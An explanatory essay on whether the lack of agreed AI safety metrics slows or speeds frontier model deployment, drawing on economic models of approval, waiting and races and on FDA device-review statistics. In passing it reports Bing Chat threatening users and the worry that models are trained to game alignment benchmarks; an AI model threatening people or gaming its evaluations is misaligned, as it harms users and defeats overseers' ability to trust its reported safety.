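# Do missing safety metrics slow or speed the deployment of capable AI?

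## What an agreed safety metric is, and who must prove what

An agreed safety metric is a measurement, with a pass mark, that a product's developers and the people who judge it both accept as showing that the product is safe enough. Carmakers and the makers of most medical devices have many such metrics. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have few. They do a lot of testing before release, but they mostly choose the tests and pass marks themselves. People who have written on this or related questions lean towards opposite views on whether the lack of agreed metrics slows or speeds the release of capable models.

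One answer is that missing metrics slow deployment, because cautious people will not use a system if nobody can show that it is safe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He complained that nobody can look inside a modern model and set firm limits on what it will do. Companies therefore keep such models out of high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage assessment, the law is an obstacle because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly warned of "stunted adoption" if people lack confidence in the reliability of AI agents, in its February 2026 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

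The other answer is that missing metrics let companies release products, because nobody can show that a system is dangerous and so nobody has grounds to stop it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, come close to this view, though they write about regulation and mention metrics only in passing. They argue that politicians and some researchers ask for strong evidence of harm before regulating, but the available evidence leans towards harms that are easy to measure, and companies withhold much of the rest. Rules that would force disclosure are then delayed for lack of the evidence they would have produced. One of their examples is Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft patched it without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. One group they criticise,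 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, asks for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal", which is a narrower demand than Casper and his colleagues' argument suggests.

The same person can hold both views. In the 2025 essay, Amodei also complains that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of danger and to win support for action. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for slower gains in capability so that work on risk could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026).

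### The parts of a metric

A metric has three parts: a quantity, a way of measuring it, and a pass mark. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services in force since November 2025, has all three. The quantity is the share of sampled outputs free of 31 listed risks. The test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. The pass mark is 90%, so a service can pass even if one in ten sampled answers contains a listed risk.

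A metric can have all the parts and still measure the wrong thing. The list starts with incitement to subvert state power and includes discrimination, breaches of business ethics and unhelpful answers in medical services. It does not include a model escaping its operators' control. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, also doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter provisions, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

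Choosing what to measure is often the hard part. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, separate the target of a measurement from the instrument, and use cars to show how the target changes. Road safety at first meant better drivers. Later it meant a car's "crashworthiness", which in Europe came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Their AI example is misinformation. An evaluator can check a model's output for factual accuracy, but finding out whether people believe a false statement takes experiments with people, and tracing how it spreads takes a study of the wider system, so no single score covers all three.

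An agreed metric lets outsiders compare companies. If each company sets its own quantity, test and mark, outsiders cannot tell whether "safe" means the same thing at one company as at another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines harmonisation as a common minimum floor and a shared measurement procedure, with any company free to be stricter. Auditors could then check results across companies, and a developer with weak triggers could no longer claim that its commitments match everyone else's.

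Agreeing on a safety metric is partly a political problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that professional AI assessors have no universally accepted standards and no consensus on who should write them. Participants from several organisations suggested that their own organisation was best placed to write them, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment.

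### Missing, disputed, weak and failed

People mean several different things when they say that AI "lacks safety metrics." A metric is missing when nobody has a settled way to measure something. For example, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A metric is disputed when rival versions exist and the parties don't agree on one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for instance, each define a dangerous level of hacking ability, but Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

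A weak metric is one that people use even though it measures the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mainly reflect a model's general capability. A product can also fail a sound metric, as a Chinese chatbot would if only 85 of every 100 answers were clean.

A headline about a product "held back over safety" could describe any of these states, and the delays to AI models in 2026 are ambiguous in the same way. The boundaries between the states are also unclear. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. If it did, a metric that looked usable last year is now weak.

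### Who carries the burden of proof

An approval regime keeps a product off the market until someone shows that it is safe enough, while an open regime lets a company sell it until someone shows that it is too dangerous. The regimes differ in who must produce the evidence and in whether the product can be sold if nobody does. People who expect delay tend to picture an approver, perhaps a regulator or a bank's risk department, while Casper and colleagues picture a government that has to justify stepping in. Actual rules often mix the two regimes, and American law on medical devices and cars includes a range of these mixtures.

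Full premarket approval is the most demanding route for a medical device and applies to the highest-risk group, Class III. The maker must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective, using evidence about that particular device, usually including clinical trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must agree before the device can be sold.

Most moderate-risk devices take an easier path, called 510(k) clearance. NIH's *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023) explains that the maker supplies data showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device that the FDA has already cleared. The predicate in effect sets the standard the new device must meet, so the maker of a new blood-pressure cuff does not need to work out how safe a cuff ought to be.

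Devices of low or moderate risk that resemble nothing on the market would fall into Class III simply because they are new. The De Novo route lets the maker argue for a lower class by proposing a set of controls, such as a performance test specific to the device type, and explaining why they are enough. The FDA aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to supply more information. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a successful request creates a new device type with published rules, and the device becomes a predicate. Later makers can then use the lighter 510(k) path, according to FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021). The first maker therefore does much of the work of creating a metric that its rivals can use, which may be one reason researchers have found longer waits among first entrants.

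The FDA treats a failed test and a missing one as separate grounds for refusal. It may decline a request because the controls are not enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective, or because the data are insufficient to tell. In both cases the device stays in Class III and the maker may not legally sell it.

With cars, by contrast, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets federal standards, which set a minimum level of performance, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020) restated in a notice on test procedures. When a maker of tow-truck bodies in Chattanooga wrote in November 1971 to complain that the agency had no record of approving the position of his clearance lamps, NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles or equipment. The agency's powers apply later, and its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) includes chapters on the duty to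 report defects, notify owners and provide a remedy. So cars have agreed metrics, but manufacturers judge whether their own vehicles meet them. If no standard covers a feature, the manufacturer has nothing to certify for it and can still sell the car.

California's law SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This goes a step further than the rules for carmakers, who certify against a standard that the government wrote, because AI developers write the standard too.

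### Capability thresholds and safety cases

The thresholds in these frameworks are the closest thing frontier AI has to a common practice. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards or hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in nine of twelve company policies, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI uses two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model reaches Critical if it poses a new kind of threat, and it then needs adequate safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to deploy it.

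A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers a response when a model reaches it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, stresses that the industry's tests look for dangerous abilities and do not verify that a model is safe or reliable. A model below every threshold might still be unreliable, or dangerous in a way that nobody tested for.

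Companies also define their thresholds for hacking differently. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on the extra harm expected compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for hacking. An earlier version had put off setting one, and Anterola and colleagues record that the company then dropped the category. They add that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for a third party to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

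A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to argue that the system is safe, instead of reporting that no warning signs appeared, and can combine several kinds of evidence when no single metric is enough. The argument still depends on sound measurements. Cotra thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for much auditing of such arguments, because companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

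### Stages of deployment

"Deployment" covers several events, each with different decision-makers who want different proof. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release. Limited release gives access to selected users, and general release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer. Adoption comes later, when an organization such as a hospital or bank decides to rely on the model.

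The amount at stake also depends on how a model is released. Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm a model would cause if anyone could use it online through the developer's servers, then multiply by an exposure factor for other kinds of release. The factor is 1 for this kind of public access and lower when only trusted users have access. It can exceed 1 when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The researchers describe their values as illustrative guesses, but the structure is useful because it helps explain why doubt that would rule out publishing the weights might be tolerable when releasing the model only to a short list of vetted customers.

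While a model is still inside the company, there may be no outside judge of its safety. OpenAI's Critical level applies at that stage, while its High level requires security controls during development but safeguards against misuse only at deployment. A developer can also delay general release voluntarily. No law required Anthropic to delay its first Claude model, but Amodei told an audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company did so by roughly six months because it was not sure of the model's safety properties.

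Adoption can lag well behind release. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in a passage quoted in Goodwin's *America's AI Action Plan Emphasizes Governance and Risk Management* (2025), identified the bottleneck as slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare, and not necessarily the supply of models. Among the causes it listed were "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", distrust and complicated regulation, so missing standards are only part of the government's explanation.

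### What would show cause

The effect of a missing metric is the difference between the date a product reached a given stage and the date it would have reached that stage if an agreed metric had existed. Only the first date can be observed, so the second has to be estimated from a comparison. With an agreed metric, a product might have come out sooner if it passed the test, or later or never if it failed.

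If a product had no agreed safety test and arrived late, that is only weak evidence that the missing test delayed it. Such products are usually also new, complicated and unfamiliar to the people judging them, and any of these could delay them. Competition could also speed up a release, with or without an agreed test. Better evidence would come from comparing similar products before and after a test was agreed, or one technology in two countries with different rules. Statements by the people who made the decision also help, though a company has reasons to describe any delay as prudence. Amodei's account of the first Claude is decent evidence that doubt about safety held a model back, but it doesn't show whether an agreed test would have shortened or lengthened the six-month delay.

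A case where the metric already existed is also different from one where everyone waited for it. Formal standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to the ITU. Even if a finished test would get a product to buyers sooner, waiting for a committee to write the test could take more time than the test saves.

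## What economic models predict

A missing test can stop every release under one set of rules and allow every release under another. Suppose each new product has a 90% chance of being safe. An approval regime allows a release only if the evaluator is at least 99% sure the product is safe, while an open regime blocks it only if the product is more likely to be unsafe than safe. Without a test, confidence stays at 90%, so the approval regime allows no releases and the open regime allows them all, including the one in ten that is unsafe.

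Now add a test that safe products pass 95% of the time and unsafe products pass 5% of the time. Among 1,000 products, 855 of the 900 safe ones pass, and so do 5 of the 100 unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

- confidence of safety after a pass: 855 ÷ (855 + 5) = 99.4%
- confidence of danger after a failure: 95 ÷ (95 + 45) = 68%

A pass is enough for the approval regime to release a product, and a failure is enough for the open regime to block one. Both regimes therefore release the same 86% of products, whereas without the test the approval regime releases none and the open regime releases all of them.

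This agreement is fragile because it depends on both the starting chance of safety and the test's accuracy. With the same test, the two regimes agree only if the starting chance of safety is between about 84% and 95%. Below that range, a pass still leaves the evaluator less than 99% sure of safety. Above it, a failure is more likely to be a false alarm than a real danger, so it doesn't change the open regime's decision. If the starting chance is 90%, a test that is right 90% of the time or less changes no decision in either regime, and the regimes agree only if the test is right at least about 92% of the time.

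| Starting chance of safety | How often the test is right | Approval regime releases | Open regime releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | no test | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 95% | 0% | 77% |
| 97% | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| 40% | no test | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 95% | 0% | 41% |

A test that is right 80% of the time has the same effect here as no test. So if a developer thinks a test is 95% accurate but the regulator thinks it is 80% accurate, the regulator will act as if the test did not exist. If developers gamed the test so that half of the unsafe products passed, a pass would give only about 94% confidence that a product is safe, and an evaluator who knew this would go back to releasing nothing.

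Tests can speed up deployment in open regimes as well as in approval regimes, as the rows for a 40% chance of safety show. If people start out thinking that a product is probably dangerous, even an open regime blocks it without a test, and a test lets some products out.

### The value of waiting

In the example the test is free and gives its result at once, but real evidence takes time. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a theory of when to wait for it in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Someone who can act now or later holds something like a financial option. Acting uses up the option, and if the action is hard to reverse, the chance to act later with better information is gone. Acting now is therefore worthwhile only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by at least the value of waiting.

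If releasing a safe product is worth 10 to society and releasing an unsafe one is worth −60, releasing a product with a 90% chance of being safe is worth 9 − 6 = 3 today. If a test that correctly classifies 95% of safe products and 95% of unsafe ones will be ready in a year, waiting for it and releasing only products that pass is worth 8.25 next year, or 7.5 today at a 10% discount rate. Waiting is better, even though releasing the product today would do more good than harm on average.

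If no test is coming, waiting a year only reduces the value of releasing from 3 to about 2.7. Option value therefore justifies a delay when someone expects to learn something during it, and a metric that will stay missing gives no reason to wait. In this example, even a 6% chance that the test arrives within the year is enough to justify waiting. The case for waiting also depends on whether anyone can undo the release. If a quick recall cut the loss caused by an unsafe release from 60 to 10, releasing now would be worth 8 and waiting about 7.7.

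The theory assumes a single decision-maker who loses nothing to rivals by waiting. But an AI company that holds a model back for a year could lose much of the model's value to a competitor. That risk reduces the company's option value of waiting, but not the public's.

### Approval as a decision about when to stop

Drug regulators face a version of the same problem. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models an agency that watches a stream of trial results. The harm it observes depends on the drug's true danger plus random noise, and the agency revises its estimate of the danger as results come in. Delay annoys patients and the manufacturer, but approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation, and a later recall does not repair it. The agency does best to keep reviewing until its estimate of the danger falls to a threshold. The threshold is strict early on, when the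 agency can still learn a lot from more data, and loosens towards an ordinary comparison of the advantages and disadvantages of approval as the agency has less left to learn.

The agency in this model almost never approves a product quickly. It never formally rejects one, but some products wait forever. An agency that starts with less uncertainty about a firm approves its products sooner on average. A familiar firm with a somewhat worse safety record than average can even get approval sooner than an unknown one. So if a missing metric leaves the agency more uncertain at the start, the model predicts a longer review.

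Carpenter repeats Dixit's warning that a noisier stream of results can reach the barrier sooner because it fluctuates more. If the data carried no information, the agency would gain nothing by waiting and would have to decide on its first impression, as in the example with no test.

The first product for a disease also has an advantage in Carpenter's model, because patients who have no other treatment press the agency hardest. Among medical devices, however, researchers have found that first entrants wait longer. The two findings may be compatible, because a first entrant can have public pressure on its side but no established standard for evaluating its product, and Carpenter modelled only the pressure.

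In Carpenter's model, evidence arrives on its own, but in practice the firm pays for it and can give up. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm and an evaluator. The firm pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The evaluator's break-even point is the level of confidence at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. It is 99% if a bad product does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, and 50% if the harm and good are equal. Part of the difference between approval and open regimes may therefore be a disagreement about the relative size of these harms and benefits.

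Henry and Ottaviani model a firm that researches a product before seeking approval. The firm applies when the evidence is good enough, and abandons the product when the evidence is so bad that further research is not worth paying for. They compare an evaluator who can always ask for more evidence with one who commits to a pass mark before research starts. The first evaluator does not pay for the research, so asks for a lot of it. Firms foresee this and abandon products earlier, including some good ones. The second evaluator chooses a lower pass mark to keep firms researching for longer, which leaves both the evaluator and the firms better off.

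This is the clearest theoretical support for the view that missing metrics delay products that need approval. An agreed pass mark speeds approval because the standard is lower and fewer firms give up before reaching it. It also leads some firms to start research when they would otherwise have done none.

The history of drug regulation is only a rough check on these models. Henry and Ottaviani match the evaluator who keeps asking to the FDA after the 1938 drug law, which Congress passed in response to about 106 deaths from a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. They match the evaluator who commits to the FDA after the 1962 drug law. Carpenter cites a study that found innovation fell after the 1962 law, with small firms hit harder than large ones. But that law also required, for the first time, proof that drugs work, so the effect of the change in predictability can't be isolated.

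A pass mark also encourages firms to submit products that only just pass. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and chooses when to submit it. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those slightly below its standard, so the average product it approves is often no better than the minimum it would accept.

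### Quality that buyers cannot see

A missing metric can delay sales even when no regulator is involved. In a 1970 article on the market for used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can shrink or collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Sellers of good cars find this price too low and leave, so average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more sellers leave.

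The same can happen with safety. Suppose a safe product costs 8 to make and is worth 10 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 3 and is worth 4. If half of the products are safe and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most 7. Makers of safe products cannot cover their costs, so they leave, and only unsafe products remain, at a price of 4. If 90% of products are safe, buyers will pay up to 9.4 and the market survives. At least two-thirds of products must be safe for buyers to pay the 8 that a safe one costs to make.

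In this model, a missing metric delays safe products while unsafe ones stay on sale. Release counts might show no slowdown, because the delay would come later, when hospitals or banks decide not to rely on the product or insurers exclude a risk they can't price. Warranties, reputations and independent certification can help, and an agreed metric is useful partly because it makes certification cheaper.

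How well Akerlof's model applies to frontier AI depends on how much developers know. In his model, sellers know which cars are bad. If nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would undermine human control, as Ajeya Cotra argues, then the developer may be nearly as ignorant as the customer. Ignorance on both sides lowers what customers will pay, but it does not drive careful developers out as Akerlof described, because they cannot tell that their own product is better. His model is a better fit for ordinary problems, such as how often a system makes mistakes at a particular job, because developers have data on these that customers lack.

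### Races between developers

Customers and regulators can slow a developer down, while rivals mostly push it to go faster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of AI rivalry in which several teams race to build a very powerful system. Each team chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its system works safely. If the system fails, everyone suffers a disaster. Teams also mind a rival's success to some degree, which the researchers call enmity and assume is the same for every team. At maximum enmity, losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster.

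More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk. The surprising result concerns information. Take two teams with maximum enmity, and let capability count for up to twice as much as precautions. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

- none, if no team knows anybody's capability, including its own
- 33%, if each team knows only its own capability
- 42%, if each team knows both

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions, because a little extra speed could decide the race. Teams have less to gain from doing so when they know nothing about their position.

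The information in the model is about capability, so the result is more a warning about the tests behind capability thresholds than an argument against safety metrics. The teams already have a perfect safety metric, since they know exactly how much risk goes with each level of precaution, and they race anyway. If developers publish the results of capability tests, the public could learn how dangerous an AI model might be, but rivals could also learn how close they are to each other.

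Later work found that the result about information depends on Armstrong and his colleagues' assumption that the team with the highest score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, so that a small lead improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. Full public information then raises the risk only when small leads are decisive enough, compared with each state knowing only its own capability. In one plotted example, it starts to raise the risk when a lead equal to a tenth of the full range of precautions gives about a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, public information reduces the risk, because states that see they are far apart compete less.

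Researchers have illustrated the model with two cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was public proof of a small lead, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and both had other causes.

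Even perfect knowledge of the danger might not stop a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both know how the risk of a disaster grows as they advance the technology. Each would rather stop at some point if the other stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the percentage gain in profit from going a little further falls to the added risk. If each firm learns of the other's stop slowly, neither can count on a quick response to its own stop, and racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a little more transparency can make things worse, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

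A shared safety metric would therefore need a way to check that rivals act on it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor joined in. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on their attitudes to risk, their early habits, their opponent's choices and their fear of falling behind. This suggests that better measurement of risk would not remove all of the pressure to race, although people playing a game for small stakes are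 a weak stand-in for companies with lawyers, investors and safety teams.

Race models tend to predict that missing safety metrics speed deployment. This is unsurprising, because they generally leave out customers who refuse an unsafe product and regulators who block it, the two main reasons a missing metric might cause delay.

### Learning before use or through use

The models described so far are meant to predict what firms, buyers and regulators will do. Other economists have asked how fast society should adopt AI while its harms remain uncertain, and have reached opposing conclusions.

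*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might cause a disaster. Society learns over time whether the danger is real. If the disaster happens, some industries that adopted the technology cannot switch back to the old one. The best path is usually to adopt slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Private firms adopt too fast because they do not bear all the damage. One example is disinformation, which could harm democracy while earning money for social media platforms. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarised the policy advice as a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors.

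This is option value applied to a whole economy, and it depends on learning that continues while people wait. The main model assumes that society learns as time passes, however much or little it uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questions this assumption. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, slower adoption also slows learning, and it is generally better to adopt faster so that problems come to light and regulators can react. This case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of the exchange, concludes that a pause makes sense if people can learn about harms during it, and that otherwise there is little alternative to pressing on unless the fears are severe.

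The disagreement depends partly on whether pre-release tests can predict harm in use. A test that did so would let society learn about harms without widespread adoption, which would remove much of Gans's reason for early release. Without such a test, use may be the main source of evidence, so Gans's argument implies that a missing metric is a reason to release sooner.

Gans's case also depends on whether the harm appears early and can be undone. People discovered Bing Chat's threats to users by using it, and Microsoft could change the product. But a model might help someone make a biological weapon without any smaller harm beforehand to serve as a warning, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Gans's case is much weaker for harms like these, and the summary in *Economic Policy* describes the exchange as one about risks short of human extinction.

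Some economists have studied how to combine checks before and after release. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines activities, such as company mergers, that reveal their effects only once they have begun but are costly to undo. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares advance approval with later withdrawal and liability, and finds that approval rules should be lenient wherever regulators use them. Limited release is a practical way to combine the two kinds of checks, since it produces some evidence from use while putting fewer people at risk.

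Safety research can also produce knowledge without any customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI under ten different assumptions about how productive such research is. Requiring a minimum level of safety research early on cut the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. Delaying development at a late stage helped less consistently, mainly where research became more productive with more capable models or more computing power, or where the danger lasted beyond the period of fastest progress. A regulator who is unsure how productive safety research will be may be unable to promise both a limit on risk and a deadline. The numbers depend heavily on the model, but the ranking supports working on safety measurements early rather than stopping development at the last moment to wait for a test.

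### Who produces the metric

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, note that neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Gans lets firms or regulators decide how much to learn. In their own model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms, and the regulator can act only after launch. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, finding harm only gets the firm fined. If the regulator bans such products and charges the maximum fine for known harm, a firm that investigates can avoid the ban but makes no profit. The firm does better not to investigate in either case, so rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently after launch remove the firm's reason to investigate beforehand.

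In the model, competition makes each firm investigate less, though several firms together may still find more than one would alone. The model fits products that are hard to change once on sale, such as asbestos, better than software that a company can patch. Still, it offers a reason why safety metrics might stay missing in an open regime, because the firms best placed to create them could be worse off if they did.

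Approval regimes give firms the opposite incentive, because firms cannot sell without evidence. But they can still shape that evidence. Henry and Ottaviani consider a firm that controls the research, can apply only once, and faces no cost or delay in gathering evidence. Its chance of approval is the starting probability that the product is safe divided by the probability the evaluator requires. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow had derived the same result in 2011 for a firm free to design any test. With the numbers from the opening example, the chance of approval is 90 ÷ 99, or about 91%, compared with 86% under the ordinary test. All 900 safe products are approved, along with about 9 of the 100 unsafe ones, and the evaluator is exactly 99% sure that each approved product is safe, which is the minimum it requires.

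Henry and Ottaviani find that society can do better by leaving firms in charge of research when research is expensive or delay is costly, because a demanding evaluator causes firms to abandon too many good products. But their model assumes that the evaluator knows exactly how the firm ran its research. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which researchers could use private information to pick a favourable sample. The researchers always gained from being able to do so, and the people judging the results did not respond as the theory predicted.

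Nearly all of these models treat as fixed what the test measures, how accurate it is and, usually, who has to accept it. Carpenter deliberately leaves out firms' influence on the regulator to see what would happen without it. But frontier AI developers mostly choose their own tests and pass marks.

Companies that already meet a standard may also want to keep it. Carpenter quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi on American limits for cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms complied, they stopped asking for changes to the rule, presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. An AI company could support a metric that its own model passes but smaller rivals cannot afford to run.

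It is hard to tell from dates alone whether a safety metric sped up a product's release. If the metric appears shortly before the release, it may have made the release possible, or the firm may have pushed for the metric because the product was ready. In the second case, the metric sped up the release much less than the timing suggests.

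## Statistical studies of drug and device approval

The FDA's records partly solve the problem of inferring causes from dates, because the agency logs when each application arrives and when it decides, and has published evaluation criteria for some products but not for others. No study of these records isolates the effect of a missing safety metric. Researchers have instead measured the effects of being first in a product category, newly published guidance, a long wait for survival data, and a move from strict rules to lighter ones.

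### How long reviews take

The economist Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the FDA took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer to review the first device of each type than the next firm's device. The data, described in an earlier version in Stern's 2014 dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, cover 847 approved high-risk devices that firms submitted from 1977 to 2007. The devices fall into 249 narrow product codes, such as silicone breast implants. Stern compared the first applicant in each code with the first firm to apply after the FDA had approved that pioneer, adjusting for the year, the medical specialty, priority review and the firm's experience with the agency. Among later entrants, order of entry made no clear difference to review time.

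Stern could test whether reviewers take longer because they don't know the technology, since the first device in a new FDA code sometimes works in a way they already know. For example, the agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electric pulses, in 1984. From 1997, it gave new codes to some redesigned models, including a group with two electrodes in the heart instead of one.

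Stern sorted heart devices into eight families by function, which together contained 36 codes. In a model that included both kinds of "first", being the first device in a code delayed approval by 5.3 to 7.2 months, while being the first in a family added no measurable delay.

That second estimate is very imprecise because only eight devices can be first in a family, and the data are compatible with a delay of nine or ten months for real novelty. Stern has good evidence that a new code brings a delay even when the technology is familiar, but not that novelty causes no delay.

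Stern's own explanation is that nobody has settled what an application in the new code should contain or how to judge it. The FDA sometimes settles this by publishing guidance, and review times fell after each of the four guidance documents that Stern studied:

| Heart device | Guidance published | Average review before (months) | Average review after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
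| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 |

Stents are small mesh tubes that hold an artery open, and drug-eluting stents carry a medicine that helps stop it narrowing again. When Stern matched these applications with similar ones in codes that had no guidance, the drop was 6.1 months, or 41%.

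This is the most direct evidence that an agreed method of evaluation speeds approval, but only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance. The FDA also chose when to publish the guidance. By then it had received applications for five drug-eluting stents and approved four, so its reviewers had years of practice. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 because only the quickest approvals among more recent applications would have shown up yet. Every application that followed the guidance dates from 2008 or later, so the same problem could make those reviews look shorter than they were. Matching on the year of submission should remove some of this bias.

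Guidance is also less than a full safety metric because it describes what evidence firms should submit and how the agency will assess it but doesn't have to set a passing threshold.

The first drug in a market tends to be reviewed faster than later ones. Stern cites a 2010 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, who found that the second drug waits just over a week longer than the first. In Stern's own analysis of 693 drugs, each later place in the order of entry lengthened the review by about 2%. For devices, each later place shortened it by about 1%. Drug makers usually know that they will need three phases of randomised trials. For devices, the law allows many kinds of study, and firms often learn what the FDA wants only during the review.

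In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. The standards may have been unclear, or the first trial may just have been unconvincing, and a firm would probably describe both situations in much the same way.

The contrast with drugs would make sense if patients' pressure on the agency, as in Carpenter's model, speeds approval of the first product only where the test is settled. But drugs and devices differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

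### Which projects firms start

Delay in review is the easiest effect to measure, but a firm may never start a project if it expects to wait too long for proof that the drug works. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams looked for this effect in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). If a trial has to show that a drug extends patients' lives, it takes longest when those patients would live for years without the drug. One trial in metastatic prostate cancer had a median follow-up of 12.8 months, while one in localised prostate cancer took 9.1 years. Firms usually file their patents before such trials begin, so a long trial leaves fewer years of patent-protected sales.

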